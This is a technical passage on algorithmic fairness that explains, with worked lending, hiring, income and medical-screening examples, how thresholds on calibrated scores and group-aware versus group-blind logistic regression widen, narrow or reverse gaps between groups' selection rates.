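For each man M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for each woman it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The difference of 0.98, added to the 0.02 in the records, gives the full gap of 1. In general, a group's selection rate is its mean score plus its mean margin complement. If the score is calibrated within groups, the mean score is the base rate, so the mean margin complement equals FP − FN, the group's error balance. But one can compute the margin complement for each applicant before anyone knows the outcomes. (Plecko and Bareinboim also split it by causal pathway, and base a proposed legal standard of business necessity on the result.)

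They call the opposite case "bias amelioration". Suppose 95% of group A and 55% of group B repay, and the lender again knows only each applicant's group. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves everyone. The margin complements are 0.05 and 0.45, and their difference cancels the 40-point gap in repayment. But if the lender raises the threshold to 0.6, it approves all of group A and nobody in group B.

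### The average over all thresholds

The gap in this example is 0 at some thresholds and 1 at others, but its average over all thresholds is 0.4, the same as the base-rate gap. The average gap equals the base-rate gap for any score calibrated within groups.

To see why, let the threshold c move evenly from 0 to 1. An applicant with score v passes every threshold up to v and fails every threshold above it, so the applicant passes for a share v of the range. A group's selection rate s(c), averaged over all thresholds, is therefore its mean score, and calibration makes the mean score equal to the base rate:

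∫₀¹ s(c) dc = mean score = p

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

∫₀¹ [s_A(c) − s_B(c)] dc = p_A − p_B

In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) prove that the signed gap, averaged over all thresholds, equals the difference in mean scores whether or not the score is calibrated. In the lending example, the gap is 1 for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.95 and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.4. In the hiring example, the gap is 1 for only 2% of the range.

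So a calibrated score that shrinks the gap over some range of thresholds must amplify it over another. This always happens when the base rates differ and nobody's score is exactly 0 or 1. The lender approves almost everyone at thresholds close to 0 and almost no one at thresholds close to 1, so the gap is close to zero at both ends and must exceed the base-rate gap somewhere in between. A perfect score, which is 1 for everyone who will repay and 0 for everyone else, avoids this because it produces the same gap as the data at every threshold above 0.

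The less informative the score, the larger the gap can be. Suppose the base-rate gap is 0.2 and all scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. There is no gap at thresholds below 0.3 or above 0.7, so the gap must average 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 across the thresholds in between. The formula for decisions that satisfy sufficiency, (p_A − p_B) / (PPV − FOR), is the special case where the score has only two values, PPV for the people the lender selects and FOR for the people it rejects.

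All of this requires the score to be calibrated within each group. In the running example, the group-blind lender's score is calibrated for the applicants as a whole, but its mean is about 0.52 in group A and 0.48 in group B, while the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. The average gap is therefore only 0.04. Because this lender satisfies equalized odds, no threshold amplifies the base-rate gap.

### A reversal

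Moving the threshold can reverse the gap even when the score is calibrated within both groups. Suppose half the applicants in group A score 0.9 and half score 0.3, for a base rate of 0.6. In group B, 60% score 0.55 and 40% score 0, for a base rate of 0.33. The base rate is 0.27 higher in group A, but a threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of group A and 60% of group B.

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
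|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.55 | 50% | 60% | −0.10 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.9 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Above 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves more of group B, although group A repays almost twice as often. Most of group B scores just above the threshold. The better half of group A scores far above it, but the size of the margin doesn't affect the approval rate. Weighting the approval gap in each range of thresholds by the width of that range gives 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.27, which must equal the difference between the groups' average scores.

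Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in a signed average, so researchers often measure how far apart two groups' scores are by averaging the absolute gap instead, which is 0.32 here. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two score distributions. This is the smallest average change to one group's scores that would give them the same distribution as the other's. They also show that it equals the average share of decisions that this change would alter if the threshold were drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Here, adjusting group A's scores to match group B's in this way would alter an average of 32% of the decisions about group A.

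*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) proves that the difference in mean scores can never exceed this distance. For a calibrated score, the average absolute gap is therefore at least as large as the base-rate gap, and the two are equal if no threshold reverses the gap. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) computes this average gap as the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, and *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) interprets it as an average over a business's possible decision policies.

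These measures exist because the usual demographic parity gap depends on a single threshold, a limitation Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness Through Matching*. Miroshnikov and colleagues report that data scientists in finance usually build and review a score before anyone has chosen a threshold. Giving the two groups the same mean score, a common shortcut in training, does not protect against every later choice of threshold, because equal means only guarantee that the signed gap averages to zero across thresholds. Jiang and colleagues aim for identical score distributions, because only those leave no gap at any threshold.

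### When must a calibrated score amplify the gap?

The averaging result shows that amplification occurs somewhere but not where. For the common threshold of 0.5, Höltgen and Oliver prove a sufficient condition. Write a(v) for the share of group A with score v, and b(v) for the share of group B. Suppose the score is calibrated within groups, and

- at every score below 0.5, b(v) is at least as large as a(v)
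- at every score of 0.5 or more, a(v) is at least as large as b(v)

Then the demographic parity gap at 0.5 is at least as large as the base-rate gap.

The proof takes four lines:

s_A − s_B = Σ [a(v) − b(v)], over scores v ≥ 0.5

≥ Σ v × [a(v) − b(v)], over scores v ≥ 0.5

≥ Σ v × [a(v) − b(v)], over all scores

= p_A − p_B

The second line is no larger than the first because it multiplies terms that are zero or positive by scores of at most 1. The third line is no larger than the second because it adds the terms for scores below 0.5, which are all zero or negative. This final sum is the difference in mean scores, which equals the base-rate gap because the scores are calibrated. (For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums.) The same proof works for any other threshold if the terms are zero or negative below it and zero or positive at or above it.

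The hiring example satisfies the condition, since all the women score below 0.5 and all the men score above it. The example with repayment rates of 95% and 55% does not, because everyone in group B has a score of 0.55, which is above the threshold, and nobody in group A has that score.

In an appendix, Höltgen and Oliver relax the two requirements to inequalities between totals. If the score is calibrated, a(v) × (1 − v) is the share of group A that has score v and will default. Adding this up over scores of 0.5 or more gives FP, the share of the group that the lender approves by mistake. Adding up a(v) × v over scores below 0.5 gives FN, the share it refuses by mistake. The relaxed requirements are that FP is at least as large in group A as in group B, and that FN is at least as large in B as in A. Together they ensure that A's error balance is no lower than B's.

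### Several calibrated scores for the same people

Different scores can be calibrated for the same population and lead to different decisions. Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with four equally common types of people. The outcome is again repayment, and each of the three scores is calibrated for the population as a whole.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Approved at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
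| True repayment rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Score that merges types 1, 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Score that merges 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Score that merges everyone | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 | 100% |

A score that merges several types assigns each of them their combined average repayment rate, so it stays calibrated but loses information. The mean score is 0.5125 in every row, but the lender approves a quarter, half or all of the applicants, depending on the row. With the score in the third row, the lender approves as many applicants as with the true repayment rates, but some of them are different people. The lender approves type 2, of whom 40% repay, and refuses type 3, of whom 55% repay.

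Suppose we add two groups to the example, A and B, which both contain the four types in equal numbers and so have the same base rate. For group A, the lender has enough data to tell type 4 from the rest. For group B, it has no data and gives everyone a score of 0.5125. The score is calibrated within each group. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 25% of group A and all of group B, a gap of 75 points despite equal base rates. At a threshold of 0.6, it still approves 25% of group A but nobody in group B.

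Calibrated scores stay closer to a group's base rate when they are based on less information. This helps the group when the threshold is below the base rate and hurts it when the threshold is above. Miroshnikov and colleagues construct a smoother case, in which a single predictor has the same average in both groups but varies twice as much in one of them. Half of each group has the good outcome. Their formulas imply that a lender who requires a probability of at least 0.2 would accept 73% of the group with the narrower spread and 62% of the other. At a threshold of 0.8, the lender would accept 27% of the narrower group and 38% of the other. At 0.5, it would accept half of each.

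### Equal groups, unequal evidence

Economists have studied this situation since Phelps's 1972 model of statistical discrimination, in which an unprejudiced employer treats groups unequally because group membership helps predict something the employer cares about. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes two sources of this discrimination. The groups may differ in their outcomes, or they may have the same outcomes but the evidence is less reliable for one of them. The source affects which fairness goals a decision-maker can reach.

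In Phelps's model, as described in Onuchic's *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), an employer wants to pay each worker a wage equal to their productivity but sees only an imperfect signal of it. If the wage equals the employer's best estimate, each group's average wage equals its average productivity, for the same reason that calibrated scores average to the base rate. Two equally productive groups then earn the same on average, even if the signal is noisier for one of them. Job offers are yes or no, so the two groups may still receive them at different rates. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) traces statistical discrimination precisely to how informative a population's observable traits are about its skill, and argues that the link holds well beyond wages.

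Noisier evidence about a group can lower or raise its selection rate. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), a model of applicants who act strategically, groups with noisier signals have lower approval rates even though they are equally productive. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that the group with less noise is under-represented in the usual case, where fewer than half of the candidates are selected. This is partly because its decision-maker takes each estimate at face value, and noise spreads a group's estimates out, which puts more of them at the top. A calibrated score corrects for the noise by pulling uncertain estimates towards the group's average, so fewer of them reach the top. In the face-value model, selecting more than half of the candidates leaves the noisier group under-represented instead.

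In real lending, groups can differ in both their base rates and the precision of their scores. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) fits a model to US mortgage data and estimates that low-income and minority applicants have a higher average risk of default and substantially less precise credit scores. Base rates alone could not explain a gap in approvals between such groups, even if every score were calibrated.

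### The running example at three thresholds

The running example has no such difference in evidence, because the test works the same way in both groups. Suppose the lender now uses a group-aware score calibrated within groups.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant repays are the group's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by how much likelier the result x is for a repayer than for a defaulter. For the test's two bell curves, centred on 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters, that factor is e^(x − 0.5). Taking logarithms gives the score v:

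ln[v/(1 − v)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + x − 0.5

The group's odds are 1.5 in A and 0.67 in B. To reach a threshold c, an applicant needs a test result of at least

x = 0.5 + ln[c/(1 − c)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]

At any threshold, members of group B need a result 0.81 higher than members of group A do to pass. (In a logistic regression, this constant shift is the group coefficient.) The bell curves then give the share of each group that passes.

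| Threshold | Result needed in A | Result needed in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.10 | −1.29 | 99.2% | 93.7% | 0.056 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.351 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 3.10 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.056 | 0.12 |

The base-rate gap is 0.2, while the gap in the lender's decisions is 0.35 at the middle threshold and less than 0.06 at the other two. The decision gap is larger than the base-rate gap at thresholds between about 0.23 and 0.77, and smaller outside that range. Höltgen and Oliver's condition holds at 0.5, because every score below 0.5 is more common in group B and every score above 0.5 is more common in group A. The decision gap is also largest at 0.5, because raising the threshold further removes more people from A than from B.

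In the running example, the gap averages 0.2 if all thresholds count equally, but people don't choose thresholds evenly across the range. Becker and colleagues at the credit agency SCHUFA also propose an average that gives more weight to thresholds with many people's scores nearby. This raises the average gap to about 0.24, because relatively few applicants score near 0 or 1, where the gap is small.

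The approved applicants also differ between the groups. At the threshold of 0.5, the lender approves applicants from both groups if they have at least an even chance of repaying. Yet 73% of the approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 66% in group B. This is because the repayment rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, and more of group A's approved applicants are far above it. An investigator using an outcome test, which treats such a difference as evidence of bias, could therefore wrongly conclude that the lender favours group B by approving riskier applicants from it. Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

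In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the groups' risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a similar objection to requiring equal error rates. When risk distributions differ, a single threshold generally produces different error rates, even though it holds everyone to the same standard. For example, the lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves 82% of repayers in group A and 54% in group B.

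### Why strict selection fails the four-fifths rule

The gap in the running example is the same at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, but the disparate-impact ratio is 0.94 at 0.1 and 0.12 at 0.9. The lender passes the four-fifths rule at any threshold below about 0.22 and fails it at any higher one. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) plots the ratio of selection rates against the threshold instead of reporting it at a single threshold.

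When the threshold is low enough to approve most applicants, the rule is easy to pass because the ratio of approval rates cannot be lower than the smaller rate. Any lender that approves at least 80% of every group therefore passes, regardless of which applicants it refuses. At a threshold of 0.1, the lender refuses 6.3% of group B and 0.8% of group A, but these refusals are too few to affect the ratio of approval rates much.

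When the threshold is high, the lender approves only people with very high scores, which are much rarer in group B. In the running example, a score of v is (v/(1 − v))^0.81 times as common in group A as in group B. This factor is 1 at a score of 0.5, about 3 at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, every approved score is at least about six times as common in group A, so group B's approval rate is at most about a sixth of group A's.

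With the same score and the same applicants, a company with many vacancies may therefore pass the four-fifths rule while a company with few fails it. An auditor who compares two employers by this ratio should at least check that they are about equally selective.

### Deciding by lottery

The lender could reproduce the base-rate gap exactly by replacing the fixed threshold with random approval, giving each applicant a probability of approval equal to their score. Someone with a score of 0.7 would have a 70% chance of a loan. A group's expected selection rate is then its mean score, which equals its base rate if the score is calibrated. In the running example, the lender would on average approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider a random classifier of this kind and note that its gap is the difference in mean scores. This is equivalent to drawing a new threshold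 uniformly between 0 and 1 for each applicant, so it averages over thresholds one applicant at a time.

Among applicants with score v, the lottery approves a share v × (1 − v) who will default and refuses an equal share who would have repaid, so each group's error balance is zero. However, the lender in the running example makes the wrong decision for 38% of applicants in each group with the lottery, compared with 29% with a threshold of 0.5. The lottery would also refuse one in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 and approve one in ten with a score of 0.1.

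## What does logistic regression do to the gap?

The lender in the running example can calculate its scores with Bayes' rule because the example supplies the base rates and the bell curves. A real lender has only past records and must fit a model to them. Logistic regression is a widely used model for such tabular data. If group membership is among its inputs, its average score for each group equals that group's base rate in the training data, but the gap in its decisions can still be larger than the gap in base rates.

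### The model

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability:

z = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The total z is the log-odds of the score v, or ln[v/(1 − v)]. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a z of −2.2 gives 0.1. The function σ, called the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at z = 0.

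A group-aware model includes a group indicator among its inputs, here 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The indicator's coefficient, c_G, is negative if members of B get lower scores than members of A with the same other inputs. The score that Bayes' rule gave in the running example has this form, with a coefficient of 1 for the test result x and a c_G of −0.81.

### What the fit guarantees

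Training looks for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For a person with outcome y (1 or 0) and score v, the logarithm of that probability is y ln v + (1 − y) ln(1 − v). If the person's z rises slightly, this quantity changes at the rate y − v, and z itself changes at the rate xᵢ when the coefficient cᵢ rises. At the best fit, no small change in a coefficient improves the total, so for every input

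Σ (y − v) × xᵢ = 0, over all people in the training data

The intercept acts like an input that equals 1 for everyone. Its condition is Σ (y − v) = 0, so the average score equals the overall base rate. The group indicator equals 1 in group B and 0 in group A, so its condition makes the average score in B equal B's base rate. Since the average score matches the base rate both overall and in B, it must also match in A. On the training data, the gap in average scores therefore equals the base-rate gap exactly.

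On the training data, the demographic parity gap averaged over all thresholds therefore also equals the base-rate gap, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The gap at any one threshold can be larger or smaller.

A penalty on large coefficients weakens the guarantee slightly. The popular software library scikit-learn applies one by default, and Höltgen and Oliver used the default settings. The condition for the group indicator then becomes

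Σ (y − v) = c_G / C, over group B

where C sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 by default. In their model of incomes in US census data, the coefficient for being a woman is −0.86. If sex is coded as 0 and 1, the women's scores then add up to 0.86 more than the number of women with the positive outcome. With 100 women in the data, their average score would be almost a percentage point too high. With hundreds of thousands, the discrepancy is negligible. Stronger penalties (smaller values of C) push the groups' average scores closer together.

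On new data the averages match only approximately, and only if the new people resemble the old ones. A coefficient learned where the gap was large will carry that gap to places where it is small. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, turned US census surveys into prediction tasks and found that the racial gap in a model's decisions varied substantially when they trained it in one state and tested it in others. (Their models were boosted trees, but the problem is the same.)

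Without the group indicator as an input, the fit guarantees that the average score matches the base rate overall, but not within each group. This is why the group-blind lender's scores can average 0.52 and 0.48 for the two groups when their base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. But if a weighted sum of the other inputs reproduces the indicator exactly, each group's average score still matches its base rate.

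### Correct averages can hide wrong scores

The conditions restrict sums of errors, so scores that are too high for some members of a group can offset scores that are too low for others. In the invented example below, the lender has a pass-or-fail test that half of each group passes.

| | Share who repay | Score from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed | 95% | 0.80 |
| Group A, failed | 25% | 0.40 |
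| Group B, passed | 45% | 0.60 |
| Group B, failed | 35% | 0.20 |

The average score matches the base rate in group A (0.6) and in group B (0.4). It also matches the actual rate among everyone who passed (0.7) and everyone who failed (0.3). These scores meet every condition for the best fit, even though none of the four is correct for its combination of group and pass/fail result.

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone who passed, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If the lender knew the true repayment rates, it would approve half of group A and nobody in group B, a gap of 0.5. The model misestimates these rates because the test is far more informative about group A than about group B. Passing multiplies the odds of repayment by 57 in group A and by 1.5 in group B, but the model has one coefficient for the test and multiplies the odds by 6 in both.

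Fitting a separate regression for each group would fix this, as would adding an input that multiplies the group indicator by the test result. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) warn in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* that a linear model can fit one group well and another poorly without the usual measure of fit showing it. They suggest computing the fit within each group and then averaging.

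In this example the misfit removes a gap that accurate scores would have produced, but misfit can also enlarge a gap.

### One coefficient for the whole group

Höltgen and Oliver argue that logistic regression is especially prone to amplifying gaps, because the group coefficient shifts every member's log-odds by the same amount. That shift changes a probability much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. The slope of the sigmoid at a probability of v is v × (1 − v), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9.

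They illustrate this with two people who differ only in their group. The member of group A has a score of 0.95 and the member of group B has a score of 0.90. (Their text assigns these scores the other way round, but the argument requires this order.) The log-odds are 2.94 and 2.20, so belonging to group A is worth about 0.75. Anyone else in group A must then also be 0.75 ahead of a counterpart in group B with the same other inputs:

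| Score in group B | Score of the counterpart in A | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A difference of 0.05 near the top of the range therefore becomes 0.18 at the usual threshold. Every member of group A with a score between 0.5 and 0.68 gets a yes, while someone in group B with the same other inputs gets a no.

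How much this adds to the demographic parity gap depends on how many people have scores close to the threshold. With a shift of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the coefficient changes the outcome for members of group B whose scores are between 0.32 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, it does so only for those between 0.90 and 0.95. If scores were spread evenly, the first band would contain more than three times as many people as the second. But if nearly everyone in group B scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, even a large coefficient would change few decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

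A larger difference in the middle can be correct. In the running example, Bayes' rule gives the same constant shift, and the scores are correct everywhere. The threshold amplifies the base-rate gap because many applicants have scores near 0.5. In other data, the true difference between the groups may be concentrated among people with very high or very low scores. A single coefficient then spreads it over everyone and can create a difference at the threshold that isn't in the data.

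### The running example with and without the group

If the lender has plenty of records, a group-aware logistic regression recovers the calibrated scores from the previous section. A group-blind regression can use only the test result. Since the groups are the same size, the overall base rate is 0.5. The coefficient of x is again 1 and the log-odds are x − 0.5, so the two models differ only in the group's shift. At a threshold of 0.5, they make the following decisions.

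| | Group-aware | Group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Test result needed, A and B | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Approved, A and B | 67.5% and 32.5% | 53.8% and 46.2% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.351 | 0.077 |
| Disparate-impact ratio | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 82% and 54% | 69% and 69% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 46% and 18% | 31% and 31% |
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 69.1% |

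The gap in the data is 0.2, so the group-aware model widens it by three-quarters and the group-blind model shrinks it by more than half. The group-blind model would pass the four-fifths rule and the group-aware model would fail it by a wide margin, even though their accuracy differs by only 1.4 percentage points.

The two models can have such different gaps at similar accuracy because their decisions differ only for applicants who are about as likely to repay as not. Out of every 1,000 applicants in group A, the aware model approves 137 more than the blind one, and 55% of these repay. Out of every 1,000 in group B, it refuses 137 more, and 45% of these would have repaid. In each group, changing 137 decisions makes only about 14 more of them correct.

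The blind model's scores are nevertheless wrong for both groups. Every applicant with a test result of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5, but 60% of those in group A repay, compared with 40% of those in group B. A lender that used these scores to set interest rates would overcharge group A and undercharge group B.

### When a blind model loses equalized odds

The blind model satisfies equalized odds in the running example only because the test works the same way in both groups. Leaving group membership out of the model does not by itself produce equalized odds. If repayers in group A did better on the test than repayers in group B, any cut-off strictly inside the range of results would normally give group A a higher true positive rate.

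To see how much this matters, we can change the test so that it gives everyone in group B half a point too little or too much. A group-aware regression corrects for the change. It adjusts c_G by half a point, and its decisions and its gap of 0.351 stay the same. A blind regression can only move the cut-off for everyone, and its gap changes:

| Test results in group B | Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
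|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0.077 |
| Half a point too low | 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.249 |
| Half a point too high | 0.75 | 45.0% | 55.0% | −0.100 |

The blind model can therefore shrink, amplify or reverse the gap of 0.2 in the data. In the second row, its true positive rate is 77% in group A and 60% in group B.

Tierny and colleagues divide the disparity in a linear model into direct and indirect parts, which helps explain these results. The direct part comes from the group coefficient, and the indirect part comes from other inputs that differ between the groups. They work with squared distances between distributions of predictions, but for average log-odds in a logistic regression the division is a simple sum:

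difference in average log-odds (A minus B) = −c_G + Σ cᵢ × (average of xᵢ in A − average of xᵢ in B)

For the aware model, this is 0.81 + 0.2 when the test is accurate, 0.31 + 0.7 when it scores group B too low, and 1.31 − 0.3 when it scores group B too high. The total is 1.01 in every case. Dropping group membership as an input removes the first term but leaves a difference that depends on the other inputs. In the last case the two terms have opposite signs, so removing the one that favours group A leaves a model that favours group B.

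Tierny and colleagues also include a part of the gap that comes from differences in the spread of the groups' scores. Dropping the group coefficient does not address this part either.

### Education, sex and income in New York

Real data from New York show the same kind of reversal. Höltgen and Oliver used the census data prepared by Ding and colleagues to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For the illustration, they kept only education, the most predictive input, and compared models with and without sex as an added input. They also trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and so can learn a different relationship between education and income for each sex.

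At a threshold of 0.5, each model amounts to a minimum level of education:

| | Minimum for men | Minimum for women | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (men − women) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 0.265 | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees with sex | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 0.177 | 70.3% |
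| Either model without sex | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | −0.060 | 69.9% |

An associate's degree usually takes two years of college, so the logistic regression with sex as an input has an education threshold two levels higher for women. Without sex as an input, both models use the same threshold for everyone. More women than men meet it because women in this sample are better educated. The gap reverses and becomes much smaller, while the accuracy of logistic regression falls by 0.1 percentage points.

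Höltgen and Oliver do not report New York's base rates by sex. In the national data, the share of men earning at least $50,000 is 15 percentage points higher than the share of women. If New York's gap is similar, the logistic regression that includes sex as a feature amplifies it considerably, and the boosted trees amplify it slightly.

The two models that include sex disagree only about men whose highest qualification is an associate's degree, who make up 8.8% of men. The logistic regression selects them and the trees don't, which accounts for the entire difference between the two models' gaps. This looks like the misfit that a single group coefficient can cause. Near the threshold, the logistic regression scores men too high and women too low, although its average scores are nearly right.

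However, a better model doesn't remove most of the gap. The trees still reject women with a bachelor's degree while selecting men with one. These women are 23.7% of all women in the sample, and rejecting them raises accuracy by only 0.4 points compared with the models that don't use sex. If women make up 48% of the sample, as they do nationally, this implies that roughly 48% of the women with a bachelor's degree earn at least $50,000. A slightly higher share would have put this group above the threshold and reversed the decision for nearly a quarter of women.

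Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge that a model with only one input besides sex is unrealistic, and they also compare full models on larger datasets. In these, inputs such as occupation and working hours can reproduce part of the gap after sex is removed.

### The case for including the group

Critics object that group-blind models can misjudge the risk of a whole group and harm its members. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* treats miscalibration and blindness as equivalent in practice. If group membership helps predict the outcome, the same blind score will usually correspond to different risks in different groups, as it does for the blind lender.

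*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example in its 2018 version from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS scores that ignored gender. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Across the scale, women were roughly as risky as men who scored about two points lower. A judge who detained everyone above a given score would therefore detain some women who were less risky than men the judge released. The paper argues that a rule using gender could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court upheld this practice in 2016 on the ground that it promotes accuracy.

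The second example is medical screening, where a positive decision is meant to help the patient. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, trained models of diabetes risk on survey and laboratory data from 18,000 US adults. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that used age and body mass index but not race underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of white patients.

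For example, the blind model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, which is too low for screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It gives a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, which is high enough for screening, but only 1.3% of similar patients have diabetes. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened even though the expected benefit is too small to justify it.

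The blind model also appears to reverse the gap. The model that uses race puts 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients above a 1.5% risk. If the blind model errs only in the directions described, it would screen about 79% of Asian patients and 85% of white patients, so Asian patients would be screened less despite their higher risk. This is like the lender's test that gives one group too little, because age and body mass index understate Asian patients' risk.

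### What Höltgen and Oliver reply

Höltgen and Oliver question the assumption that a model with more inputs comes closer to people's "true" probabilities and is therefore more objective, though they do not dispute that a group variable can be useful. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still make different decisions, especially about people near the threshold. In their experiments, leaving the group out never lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so they see no clear ranking that would make the aware model the default. They want anyone who uses a protected attribute to justify it.

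They also caution that leaving out the group is not enough to ensure fairness, and that in some health settings the benefits of including it may outweigh the harms. They recommend examining models with and without it where possible.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Höltgen and Oliver look mainly at overall accuracy and the demographic parity gap, which wouldn't show that a score overstates the risk of women or understates that of Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues count the people who get the wrong recommendation, but a count doesn't show how much each person loses. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* defines the screening threshold as the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. At a threshold of 1.5%, the expected benefit of screening a patient with a 2% risk is 2/1.5, or 1.33, times the cost of the test. By not being screened,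 the Asian patient in the example therefore loses, on average, a third of the cost of one test. Patients whose risk the model underestimates by more would lose more. Höltgen and Oliver cite a diabetes screening study by Coots, Goel and others for the related point that lower accuracy need not mean lower utility.

Who benefits from using the group variable also differs between cases. In the diabetes example, using it gives more screening to patients who need it, and in the COMPAS example, it keeps some low-risk women out of jail. In the loan example, it shifts loans from group B to group A, and some of the people in group B who lose loans would have repaid them. The case for a blind model is therefore stronger for the lender than for the doctor, even though the statistical mechanism is the same.

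A decision-maker who wants both a blind model and equal selection rates may have to score people partly by their likely group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate blind predictions that have the same distribution in two groups. They prove that these predictions depend on the expected outcome given the inputs and on an estimate of which group the person belongs to. A lender might then give an applicant a higher score because of an input that does not predict repayment but is common in group B. The adjustment can also change the order of applicants within a group, so that someone with better prospects ranks below someone with worse ones. When a model may use the group directly, the optimal adjustment preserves the order within each group. Höltgen and Oliver simply delete the group variable,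 which involves no such adjustment and does not guarantee equal selection rates.

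## When does training itself add to the gap?

The lender in the running example has enough records for its group-aware logistic regression to recover the correct scores, so its extra gap comes entirely from the threshold. Real models learn from limited data, and developers often stop training before a model reaches its best fit. The resulting errors can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

Researchers use "bias amplification" for three different effects. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) uses it for over-prediction, where a classifier predicts one outcome more often than it occurs. This definition doesn't involve groups. Other work uses the phrase for a demographic parity gap that exceeds the base-rate gap. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) studies an accuracy gap that is larger when one model learns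 from both groups than when each group has its own model.

Each effect can occur without the others. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, have base rates of 60% and 40%. A classifier that selects 70% of group A and 50% of group B over-predicts the positive outcome by 10 percentage points, but the gap stays at 20 points. A classifier that selects 65% and 35% doesn't over-predict overall, but it widens the gap to 30 points. Either classifier could have the same accuracy in both groups.

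### Over-prediction that accuracy requires

Some over-prediction is unavoidable for a classifier that aims only at accuracy. Leino and colleagues calculate how much when the inputs follow bell curves with the same spread for both outcomes. Let D be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations (with several inputs, this is the Mahalanobis distance). If a share p of people have the positive outcome, the most accurate classifier over-predicts it by

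s − p = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln[p/(1 − p)] / D

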